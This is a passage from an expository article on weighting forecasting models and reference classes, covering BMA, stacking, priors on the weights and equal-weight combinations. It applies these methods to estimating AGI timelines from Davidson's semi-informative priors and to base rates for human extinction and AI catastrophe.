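BMA put nearly all its weight on one program each time, as it tends to do when no candidate is true. Stacking spread the weight but did not predict noticeably better. Bhide and colleagues think the spread better represents the uncertainty about which model to use. The test scores neither support nor contradict that view. For floods, the scores are identical to three decimal places, which could be because the two programs made nearly the same predictions. If so, the weights of 0.588 and 0.412 would mean little, like the weight on bridges in the city's list. Ten test counties are also too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

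### Divergence-based weights

Stacking has no built-in protection against fitting chance patterns in a short record. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) adds some by changing what BMA minimizes. Jewson's account of Bayes' rule implies that BMA minimizes the average of the classes' separate losses plus the KL divergence of the weights from the prior weights. Vassend keeps the KL divergence but replaces the average loss with the loss of the pooled forecast.

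The prior weights in this method depend on each model's optimism, not on belief in the model. Optimism is how much better a model fits its own data than it is expected to fit new data. A model with optimism o gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−o), so models that overfit more start with less weight. The forecaster can estimate optimism by cross-validation. A class with a fixed forecast has zero optimism because its forecast is not fitted to the scored cases, so the two tram classes start with equal weights.

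Suppose only four tram lines are complete and two of them were late. Stacking puts all the weight on class B and forecasts 40%. The divergence-based method gives class B a weight of 0.73 and forecasts 32%, because moving further from equal weights would increase the divergence by more than it reduced the pool's loss. For two classes that start with equal weights, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while differences in the pool's loss keep growing with the number of cases. In long records, the divergence-based weights therefore approach those from stacking.

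Vassend compared the methods on simulated regressions with 10 to 200 observations. Each of 10 models used one to five variables chosen at random from a set of 20. In very small samples, the divergence-based method and a cross-validated version of Akaike weights predicted much better than stacking. In large samples, the divergence-based method and stacking performed equally well, and both beat the Akaike-style weights. The divergence-based weights also varied least from one sample to another.

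The second test used 12 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and combined six machine-learning models. The divergence-based method had the best log score on nine of the 12, counting one tie with stacking. Its average loss was 0.337, compared with 0.341 for stacking by log score and 0.344 for the Akaike-style weights. The largest improvement over stacking, from 0.287 to 0.270, came on the smallest dataset, which had 65 cases. On the two largest, with 1,599 and 30,161 cases, stacking did slightly better.

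## Choosing a method when few cases have been resolved

A stacking weight estimated from a few dozen cases is very uncertain. In the tram example, class B's weight is (s − 0.1)/0.3, where s is the observed share of late lines. Stacking replaces a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1. If a quarter of lines open late in the long run, the best weight is 0.5. In a record of 40 lines, s has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or 6.8 percentage points. Dividing this by the 30-point gap between the classes gives the weight a standard error of about 0.23. In more than a third of such records, class B's weight is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75.

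The problem is much worse with 10 lines. The chance that exactly k of them are late is C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k lines out of 10. The chance is 5.6% for no late lines and 18.8% for one. Stacking puts all the weight on class A in both cases.

| Late lines out of 10 | Probability | Stacking weight of class B | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 24% | 0 | 10% |
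| 2 | 28% | 0.33 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.67 | 30% |
| 4 or more | 22% | 1 | 40% |

Stacking therefore has a 47% chance of giving one class all the weight, even though equal weights are best. On average, the stacked forecast's log score is 0.037 per line worse than the true frequency's. Using class B alone would be 0.050 worse, so fitting the weights to 10 lines is only slightly better than ignoring class A.

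A noisy weight does less harm when the classes nearly agree. If their forecasts had been 20% and 30%, the weight's standard error with 40 lines would be 0.68 before stacking applied its limits, but the combined forecast would be at most 5 points from the truth.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have known since at least the 1980s that a plain average of forecasts is hard to beat. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson again found that simple combinations did better in practice than sophisticated ones, and they named this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best weighting schemes in their results often made little or no use of the forecasters' track records.

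The usual explanation is that the error in estimating the weights costs more than better weights would gain. Suppose two forecasts are right on average and have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% more. But nobody knows the best weights in advance. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the cost of estimating them, citing work by Gerda Claeskens and co-authors, as an additional variance of

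var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂)

where ŵ is the estimated weight and y₁ − y₂ is the difference between the two forecasts. Here the difference has a variance of 2.5. If the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.2, the additional variance is 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1, and the total is 0.7. The forecaster would have done better with equal weights.

Using equal weights also adds to the expected squared error, by the squared distance between the best weight and one half, multiplied by the same var(y₁ − y₂). If the estimated weight is right on average, fitting it therefore gives a lower expected squared error than equal weights only when its standard error is smaller than that distance. In this example the standard error is 0.2, twice the distance of 0.1, so equal weights give the lower expected squared error.

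In the same comparison for the tram lines, with 10 lines on record, equal weights give a smaller average squared error than stacking whenever the true frequency is between about 16% and 35%. The range narrows to 19% to 32% with 40 lines and 23% to 27% with 400. Stacking also does worse on the city's own record, where its leave-one-out score is −0.589 per line, compared with −0.562 for equal weights, which need no fitting. The example favors equal weights because the true frequency happens to lie midway between the frequencies of the two classes.

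*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that Graham Elliott worked out bounds on how much the best weights gain over equal weights, and found that the gain was often too small to offset estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes two further explanations for why equal weights do well. All the forecasts may be weak, which makes the best weights similar, or conditions may change, so that weights that suited the past no longer suit the future. Changing conditions are a particular concern for reference classes, since the target often differs from the scored cases in ways that nobody has measured.

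Equal weights are also reasonable when the forecaster has no grounds for ranking the classes. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights under two assumptions, one being that all the forecasts are expected to perform equally well. It calls this assumption "arguably a plausible default" when the forecasts' relative performance is uncertain.

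*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy generally cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because uncertainty in the underlying models can hide any difference the weights make. If a forecaster tests both sets of weights on past cases and finds no difference, the result is therefore poor evidence that the weights don't matter.

Two recent papers propose ways to make better use of a short record. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses past errors to correct the combined forecast, which requires fewer estimates than correcting each forecaster separately. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the right weight, using simulated series that each blend two standard forecasting models in known proportions. This requires a realistic simulator, and a forecaster with a handful of reference classes would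 have to guess how to build one.

### Evidence from ecology

Ecologists combine models to predict, for example, where a species lives. In *Model averaging in ecology*, Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues reviewed the methods and ran two comparisons of their own, which support different conclusions about weighting the models equally.

In the first comparison, they simulated 70 observations at a time, fitted 16 regression models and computed the weights in 19 ways. Over 100 repetitions, the typical prediction error was 1.079 for stacking and 1.110 for equal weights. Equal weighting did worse because it gave several models that predicted badly as much weight as the others. But most of the 19 methods did no better than the best nine models did individually.

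The second comparison used real records of whether short-finned eels were present at sites in New Zealand. Six models were trained on 1,000 records and tested on 500 others. Weighting the models equally gave a total log score of −184.86. Stacking put all its weight on one model, a random forest, and scored −186.82. The difference is 0.004 per record and could easily be due to chance.

Jackknife model averaging, like Yao and colleagues' version of stacking, fits one set of weights to all the leave-one-out predictions. On the eel data, it put all its weight on the model with the worst test score, −214.68. A record of 1,000 cases therefore doesn't guarantee good weights.

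Dormann and colleagues conclude that estimating weights helps mainly by removing poor models. They believe it has some further benefit, but say this needs more research. They consider equal weights a good choice once a forecaster has a set of reasonable models. This reconciles their two comparisons, because the simulation had many poor models to remove and the eel data had few.

### One full model instead of several

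A forecaster can sometimes avoid weights by fitting a single model that includes every feature. In *To select or not to select* (June 2026), Anna Elisabeth Riha and four co-authors compared this approach with selecting or averaging models. Their simplest test had two candidates, a full model that let the outcome rise or fall with one variable and a smaller model that ignored that variable. They generated data with effects from 0.01 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and repeated each experiment 500 times with samples of 20 and 100.

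They compared the full model with four alternatives:

- choosing it only if a Bayes factor favoured it by more than 6 to 1
- choosing the model with the better leave-one-out score
- BMA
- stacking

Most differences from the better of the two candidate models were below 4 units of total log score, a gap treated as too small to matter. The smaller model predicted better when the effect was very weak, and BMA slightly beat both candidates over a narrow range. As the effect grew, all four alternatives did worse for a while because they kept choosing the smaller model or giving it weight. The Bayes factor rule lost the most. Overall, the full model stayed closest to the best achievable score.

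This result depends on the prior. A common choice gives every coefficient its own normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise has the same standard deviation and the variables are uncorrelated, this choice implies that the variables together explain most of the variation in the outcome, about 83% with 5 variables and about 97% with 30. Riha and her co-authors instead put a prior on the total share of variation explained and divided that share among the variables. In a test with 100 observations and 30 relevant variables, adding variables eventually made predictions worse under the separate priors but not under the joint one. The results were similar for yes-or-no outcomes.

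For the tram lines, a full model could include both the contractor and the route. It could forecast more than 40% for a new contractor in a dense city centre, which no pool of the two separate models can do. The prior would stop a few late lines from producing an extreme forecast. However, the method requires data on each case's features, and a forecaster may have only one total for road projects and another for underground railways. Riha and her co-authors also studied only models whose effects add together, with at least as many observations as variables.

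### A prior on the stacking weights

When the classes can't be merged into one model, a prior can still keep the stacking weights from going to extremes. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a density proportional to

w₁^(α₁ − 1) × w₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × w_K^(α_K − 1)

If every α is the same, each weight has a mean of 1/K, and a larger α pulls the weights closer to equal. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), which combines forecasts of eurozone inflation and interest rates, gives the variance of each weight as (K − 1)/(αK³ + K²). With two classes and an α of 2, the standard deviation is 0.22, which is close to the sampling error of the fitted weight with 40 tram lines.

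The prior requires only a small change to the stacking algorithm:

1. Choose the weights to use in the absence of a record. These target weights can be equal or can reflect a judgement about relevance.
2. Choose a strength, S, and give each class extra credit equal to S times its target weight. This corresponds to setting α for that class to 1 plus its extra credit.
3. Run the algorithm as before, but in each round add the class's extra credit to the sum of its shares and divide by n + S, where n is the number of cases.

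Suppose 4 of the city's first 10 lines opened late. Ordinary stacking gives class B all the weight and forecasts 40%. If the city sets S to 2 with equal targets, each class gets 1 extra credit. Starting from equal weights, class B's share of the credit is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, for each late line and 0.30/0.75, or 0.4, for each of the others. Its total is 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.4 = 5.6, so its new weight is (5.6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.55. Repeating the update brings the weight to 0.66 and the forecast to 30%.

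The prior matters less as cases accumulate. If the share of late lines stayed at 40%, class B's weight would be 0.79 after 40 lines and 0.92 after 400. If the city had judged underground railways more relevant and set the targets at 0.7 and 0.3, the forecast after 10 lines would have been 33%.

The next table shows the typical error of each forecast (the square root of the average squared error), in percentage points, when 10 lines are on record.

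| True frequency | Stacking | Stacking with the prior | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.1 | 15 |
| 25% | 10.9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 10.6 | 11.7 | 15 |

The prior more than halves the error if the truth lies midway between the classes, but adds 1 to 3 points to the error if one class is exactly right. It therefore suits a forecaster who doubts that any class is exactly right.

The strength of the prior remains a judgement, and a weak prior changes little. *Locking and Quacking* (2023) uses an α of 1.01 in a related method, which in this example would lower class B's weight only from 1 to 0.95. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) also describes normal priors, which likewise pull toward equal weights. Yao and colleagues suggest a strong prior when there are many models, and mention that it could instead push most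 weights toward zero. With few cases, there would be little evidence for choosing which classes to discard in this way.

### Pseudo-BMA+ and shorter lists

Pseudo-BMA+ moderates the weights without requiring the forecaster to choose how strongly. After 4 late lines in 10, it gives class B a weight of 0.83 and forecasts 35%, while BMA gives 0.96 and forecasts 39%. Pseudo-BMA+ is a useful check on stacking when the record is short. If pseudo-BMA+ and stacking produce very different forecasts, there are too few cases to determine the weights. Stacking with a prior on the weights is still the better main method, because it is designed to improve the pooled forecast and the prior's effect fades as evidence accumulates, while pseudo-BMA+ drifts toward a single class.

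A shorter list also reduces the noise. As a rule of thumb, with n resolved cases, each additional weight the forecaster fits lowers the pool's log score by about 1/(2n) per case. The tram example has one free weight, and the actual loss with 40 lines is 0.013. Five classes whose forecasts vary from case to case have four free weights, so fitting them to 40 cases would lower the score by about 0.05, as much as the city would lose by relying on class B alone. The loss is smaller if some classes should get no weight, since stacking can't give them less than zero.

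The forecaster should shorten the list of reference classes before looking at their scores. Merging classes that share most of their cases is usually safe, because their forecasts are nearly the same. Dropping the classes that scored worst is another way of fitting the weights to the record, so it adds the same kind of error.

### Matching the method to the record

The right method depends mostly on whether one class could be true and on how many outcomes of both kinds the record contains. No fixed number of cases separates a short record from a long one. For two classes with constant forecasts, the forecaster can estimate the weight's standard error by dividing the standard error of the observed frequency by the gap between the forecasts. In the tram example, the city would need about 210 lines to bring the weight's standard error down to 0.1.

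| Situation | Method | Reason | Sign that the choice has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class could plausibly be the true model | BMA | It moves quickly to the true model and wastes little weight on the others | The leading class has nearly all the weight, but its forecasts don't match the observed frequencies |
| Many cases, with forecasts that vary between them | Stacking | It can combine classes that do well on different cases, and the weights have little sampling error | Weights fitted to half of the cases score worse than equal weights on the other half |
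| Few cases, with some outcomes of each kind | Equal weights, or stacking with a prior on the weights | The error in freely fitted weights probably exceeds the gain from them | A class that has clearly failed keeps a large weight, or one more outcome changes the forecast a lot |
| No events at all | Judged weights, updated by Bayes' theorem | Stacking would put all the weight on the lowest forecast | The lowest forecast gets nearly all the weight after a short record |

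## Weighting reference classes for AI timelines

A forecaster estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can choose from several reference classes but has almost no track record by which to weight them. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that researchers would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

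He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Each year this person learned only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI research and whether AGI had arrived. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI.

Davidson used the waiting-time model described earlier, usually with one virtual event. Its most important input is the chance of success in the first year of research, 1/N, which he called the first-trial probability.

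### Four reference classes and no formula

Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | His view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
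| Technologies with a high impact that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten in progress, with fewer than one expected per decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, by assumption | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Each open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of a solution per year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

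The supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. The class of technologies in progress is mainly a check on the method. If the same reasoning gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, it would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The class of transformative developments gives an upper limit on the probability of AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind.

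The conjectures have the best data, which the research group AI Impacts collected without selecting for difficulty, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class he found most relevant is based on a short list of successes. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

He wrote that a forecaster could in principle combine such classes with a formal weighted sum, but he "did not find it useful to use a precise formula". He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of about 1/300, perhaps higher. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains his report, warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

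A formula would have been hard to apply because two of the classes give only upper limits. A limit is not a forecast, so neither class is a candidate model that anyone could score or put into a linear pool. The forecaster can force the issue by treating the limits of 1/100 and 1/130 as if they were estimates, and using 1/300 for the scientific fields and 1/170 for the conjectures. After 64 years without AGI, these four numbers give the following chances of AGI by 2036:

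- 4.2% from the scientific fields
- 8.9% from the technologies in progress
- 7.7% from the transformative developments
- 6.4% from the conjectures

Equal weights give a pooled forecast of 6.8%. Weights that roughly follow Davidson's judgements of relevance, such as 50%, 15%, 25% and 10%, give 6.0%. Updating either set of weights on the 64 years without AGI lowers the forecast by only about 0.2 points, which is less than the 0.8-point difference between the two forecasts above.

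### The hyperprior as Bayesian model averaging

Davidson did use a formula at a later stage. What he called an "update rule" was a complete set of inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual events, the year in which to start counting failures, and the definition of a trial. He was unsure which inputs were right, so he put a probability distribution over update rules, which he called a hyperprior. He then used Bayes' theorem to update the weights on the absence of AGI by the end of 2020. This is BMA, with update rules as the candidate models and the history of AI research as a single unfinished case.

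His simplest example has two rules with equal starting weights. Under a rule that starts at 1/N, the probability of 64 failures is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 64). That is 99/163, or 61%, for the rule that starts at 1/100, and 999/1,063, or 94%, for the rule that starts at 1/1,000.

| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
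|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 50% | 61% | 39% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 50% | 94% | 61% | 1.5% |

If the weights had stayed at 50%, the pooled chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.2%. More than six decades of failure shifted the weights by 11 points, which lowers the chance to 4.4%.

Another six years without AGI, to the end of 2026, would lower the weight of the 1/100 rule only from 39.3% to 38.5%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would fall further, to 2.7%, but almost all of that decline would come from having ten years left instead of 16. With the old weights, the chance would be 2.8%.

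In the tram example, BMA's weight on a wrong answer approached 100% as the record grew. That can't happen here, because both rules lower their annual probability of AGI after every failure and the difference between those probabilities shrinks. No number of failures could push the 1/100 rule's weight below 9%. BMA's weakness on this record is that its weights change slowly. The 1/100 rule would still have a weight of about 28% after 200 years without AGI, and would take about 490 years to fall to 20%.

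Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but later argued that it isn't. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or can never make one, and a forecaster gives each possibility a probability of one half. The chance that the button will ever make a sound can't be more than 50%. But if the forecaster never updates these weights, the chance of a sound is 25% at each press, and the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. This contradicts the 50% limit, and someone could exploit the contradiction in a series of bets.

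The update matters more when the list includes a rule that made AGI by 2020 very likely. With equal starting weights on rules that start at 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, updating lowers the weight on the 1/10 rule from 33% to 7%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. A forecaster who gives the 1/10 rule a low starting weight because AGI didn't arrive in the 1960s, and then updates on the same years, counts that evidence twice.

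### "AGI is impossible" as a candidate

A forecaster can also include the possibility that nobody will ever build AGI as a candidate. This candidate assigns a probability of 1 to each year passing without AGI, so it has a perfect score until someone builds AGI. Davidson gave it a starting weight of 20% and paired it with one other rule at a time.

| First-trial probability of the other rule | Chance of AGI by 2036 without "impossible" | Chance with "impossible" | Weight of "impossible" after 2020 |
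|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

In the last row, someone who expected AGI quickly ends up with a lower forecast than someone who started at 1/100, because the optimist concludes from the failure so far that the task can't be done. Davidson found an update of that size implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

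### From 1% to 18%

His overall estimate pools rules that define a trial differently. One counts calendar years, another counts each 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI, and a third counts each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single system. On his central assumptions, they give chances of about 4%, 8% and 15% by 2036. The last two are higher because he expected labour and computing power to grow quickly, which would produce many more trials in the same 16 years.

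Davidson's central case gives each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and "impossible" 10%, which yields a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low case, at 1% by 2036, starts from 1/1,000, leaves out trials based on computing power and gives "impossible" 20%. His high case, at 18%, starts from 1/100 and puts most of the weight on rules that start counting around 2000, which leaves few failures to learn from. Davidson says he chose these weights by intuition.

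In the low case, the hyperprior has almost no effect, because its three candidates assigned the record similar probabilities of 94%, 90% and 100%. It had a larger effect when Davidson paired the calendar-year rule at 1/300 with an aggressive rule based on computing power. The second rule's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the pooled forecast fell from 13% to 8.3%.

Davidson also calculated his central estimate on the assumption that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. The probability of AGI by 2036 then falls from 8.0% to 4.6%, again largely because five of the 16 years have passed. He offered this calculation to readers who thought the state of AI research in 2021 ruled out AGI for several years. His framework deliberately excluded that evidence.

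### Why stacking fails on this record

In every one of the 64 years, the rule that starts at 1/1,000 gave a higher probability to what happened than the rule that starts at 1/100. Moving weight to the lower rule therefore always improves the pool's score, so stacking gives that rule all the weight. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 1.5%, compared with 4.4% under BMA.

The size of the advantage does not affect the weights. One year without AGI would have produced the same ones, although a single failure in 1957 is almost no evidence about whether AGI takes a century or a millennium. The forecast depends entirely on the most pessimistic candidate on the list. Adding a rule that starts at 1/10,000 would shift all the weight to that rule and lower the forecast to 0.16%, and adding "AGI is impossible" would lower it to zero.

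BMA avoids this because its weights depend on how much better one candidate predicted the record than another. "Impossible" predicted it only slightly better than the 1/300 rule, so its weight rises from 20% to 23%. Pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+ also give moderate weights. In the example with two rules, both put 42% on the 1/100 rule.

A prior on the stacking weights prevents the collapse, but the prior then largely determines the weights. If the forecaster scores the 64 years as one unfinished case, with equal target weights and a strength of 2 as in the tram example, the 1/1,000 rule gets a weight of 55%, close to the 50% she chose before looking at any data.

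### Scoring the classes on other technologies

Stacking needs a record that contains successes as well as failures, and AI research won't have one until the question is settled. A forecaster could instead score the classes on other projects by listing past attempts to build something ambitious, working out what each class would have predicted at the start of each one, and comparing those predictions with what happened. Davidson wanted someone to do this with the things that people in 1920 thought would be important in the 20th century. He also suggested collecting technological predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed crazy at the time and counting how many came true.

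His own data show why the choice of list matters. The 11 successes took a median of 75 years, so suppose that six succeeded by year 75 and five later. The chance of success within 75 years is 43% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, 20% for 1/300 and 7% for 1/1,000. On these 11 cases, the total log scores are −7.9, −10.8 and −16.3, so BMA would favour 1/100 over 1/1,000 by about 4,700 to 1.

Those odds are very weak evidence because the projects were listed for having succeeded. Davidson tried to adjust for this bias in his conservative estimate of 1/300, which implies a median wait of 299 years instead of 75. The size of the adjustment depends on how many failures are missing. If the forecaster finds nine comparable projects that went 75 years without success, 1/300 scores better than 1/100. If she finds 37, 1/1,000 scores best of the three.

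The next table shows how this changes the forecast for AGI when the pool contains only the 1/100 and 1/1,000 rules. The initial weights come from the other technologies, and the forecaster then uses Bayes' theorem to update them on AI's own 64 years.

| Failures added to the list | Successes by year 75 | Stacking weight of 1/100 | Chance of AGI by 2036, stacking | BMA weight of 1/100 | Chance of AGI by 2036, BMA |
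|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 11 | 1.00 | 8.9% | 1.00 | 8.9% |
| 9 | 6 of 20 | 0.64 | 5.4% | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| 29 | 6 of 40 | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.003 | 1.5% |

Stacking works again once the list has outcomes of both kinds, and it changes more gradually than BMA, which swings from near certainty in one rule to near certainty in the other. Both methods are very sensitive to the number of failures. The stacked forecast more than halves between the second row and the third, a far bigger change than AI's own record produced. Anyone who wants better weights for AI timelines would probably learn more from searching for forgotten research programmes than from waiting another decade.

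That search would raise its own reference class problem. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. These would add many centuries of failure, but most never had a serious scientific field devoted to them. Davidson's feasibility test, which relies on expert opinion, could exclude them. The forecaster would have to use what experts believed when each project began, since an expert who knows a project failed is likely to call it infeasible. The list should also include projects still under way, scored as unfinished.

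This bias affects the mathematical conjectures less, because the rate of 1/170 describes conjectures that were still open. If we treat the candidates as fixed annual rates, 1/100 scores about 4.5 log units higher than 1/1,000 for every 1,000 years of study, summed across conjectures, which is equivalent to odds of 94 to 1. The rates of 1/100 and 1/300 score nearly the same. The 1/170 rate may still understate the first-trial probability, because it covers open conjectures of all ages, and the easy ones are solved early while the hard ones remain open. If the typical open conjecture is 50 years old, the first-trial probability is nearer 1/120 under the waiting-time model.

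If AGI were like a theorem, the conjectures would therefore rule out the low end of Davidson's range, but he doubted that it was. Weights from other projects can show which class predicts those projects best, but not whether AGI is the same kind of project.

### Objections to treating research as a series of trials

All these calculations assume that AI research resembles repeated attempts with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut. The commenter saw no sensible probability to assign to it and no reason it should bear on all later trials, and called the resulting prior "useless".

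Davidson's report partly answers this by noting that the inputs amount to a probability distribution over the total time AGI will take, so a forecaster can choose that distribution directly, without reference to trials. For example, a 25% chance of AGI arriving within 100 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300 if each trial lasts a year. Using monthly trials instead then doesn't change the forecast. This resolves the oddity of a first trial, but the 25% still needs a justification, and the reference classes behind it are weak.

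Another objection is that the model makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, when nobody could have built it. AGI probably requires several advances, some of which depend on others. Davidson tested a version in which researchers must solve several independent problems, each with its own waiting time. He held the chance of success within 100 years fixed, so that only the timing changed. Starting from 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one problem to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because this version moves probability from early years to later ones. When the problems must be solved in order, the annual chance is much lower at first but comes within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

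The agreement depends on not knowing how many problems remain. The model assumes only that at least one is unsolved, so it gives some probability to there being just one. If the forecaster knew that three independent problems had each gone unsolved through 64 years of work, the answer would be very different. Under Laplace's rule, each would have a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance of solving all three would be 0.8%. Davidson left out such knowledge because it requires a judgement about the state of AI research. He acknowledged that his prior is less useful to readers willing to make that judgement.

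The computer scientist Joe Halpern, who reviewed the report, thought changes over time deserved more attention. He thought the parameters would need recalculating after each breakthrough. A government might also turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. He suspected that ten clever people would think of many more such factors. Davidson agreed that his report probably left out considerations nobody had thought of, and said readers should treat it as one perspective.

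### What a single average hides

Halpern's main objection applies to any linear pool. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half for heads, although we know far more about the first. In the same way, the 4.4% forecast could come from two rules that both give 4.4%, or from one that gives 8.9% and another that gives 1.5%, and the average doesn't show which.

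He proposed keeping the distributions separate, updating their weights as evidence comes in, and choosing an action by its weighted regret. The regret of an action is how much worse it does than the best action available. For each distribution, the decision-maker multiplies the action's expected regret by the distribution's weight. She then picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

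Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near under one of five equally weighted distributions and far away under the other four. The expected value of investing is 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so a decision-maker who maximizes expected value doesn't invest. The regret from investing is 1 under the four distributions where AGI is far away, and the regret from not investing is 2 under the fifth, so a decision-maker who minimizes the largest regret invests.

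The weights still matter under Halpern's rule. In this example, the decision reverses once the fifth distribution's weight falls below half the weight of each other distribution. With a record like AI's, where the evidence barely changes the weights, that could take a very long time.

His rule has an advantage when the list contains near-duplicates. Forty distributions that put AGI far away produce the same largest regret as four, provided each keeps the same weight relative to the one that puts it close. Under an average, the forty would far outweigh that one. The drawback is that a single alarming distribution can determine the decision, so it becomes more important to keep poorly supported ones off the list or give them low weights. Davidson accepted that his averaging suits only someone who maximizes expected value. He said that comparing decision rules would have required a much larger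 study, with a list of possible actions and the value of each if AGI arrived at various times.

### Pooling experts and rival models

Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point for combining with other forecasts. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities for the coming decades, and he advised readers to move towards them in proportion to their trust in the surveys. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated how much computing power it might take to train a transformative AI system and when that much would be affordable. Her probabilities were slightly higher than his. The evidence from economic history was mixed. US income per person had grown very steadily for 150 years, which is evidence against a coming break from that trend, but some long-run models of world output predicted much faster growth this century.

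None of these weights is based on past fit. "In proportion to your trust" is a judged weight, like the 30% that Davidson gave to each kind of trial. Taking the median of an expert panel is also a choice of weights, since it gives every member one vote whatever their record. To weight by past fit, the forecaster would need resolved questions that the same experts or models had answered in advance. Such questions exist for events a year or two away. It is uncertain whether skill at those carries over to a date decades ahead. Assuming that it does is the same exchangeability assumption the forecaster makes when she scores reference classes on vaccines or tram lines.

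Pooled forecasts must also concern the same event. Davidson's definition requires AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks for no more than a human would cost. A survey question might instead concern machines that outperform people regardless of cost, or the automation of most jobs, and these events could occur decades apart. Pooling forecasts of different events can make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't. Davidson admitted that his method is not very sensitive to small changes in the definition, because the judgements behind its inputs are too vague to reflect them.

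## Weighting reference classes for catastrophes that have never happened

Humans have never gone extinct and AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so forecasters have to estimate the rate of each from other kinds of cases. They have used natural extinctions, displaced species, new technologies, and wars and plagues, and the resulting rates differ by factors of thousands.

### What forecasters count

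In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. They compared this with extinction rates estimated from the mammal fossil record, which run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year.

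The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

This observation doesn't include an annual rate, but a count of lost species suggests one. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluates 29,400 vertebrate species and reports about 543 known losses since 1900. Over 120 years, that is roughly 1 in 6,500 per species per year, or 77 times the background rate the paper uses. This average includes both species that humans hardly disturb and species they hunted, and it applies to humans only once something more capable exists.

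The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. A reader of the results listed precedents that support the sceptics, including that nobody has ever developed a technology able to kill everyone. This class contains no events, so its estimated rate depends on the forecaster's starting assumption. For the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 1 in 82, while the waiting-time model with a first-year probability of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 1,080.

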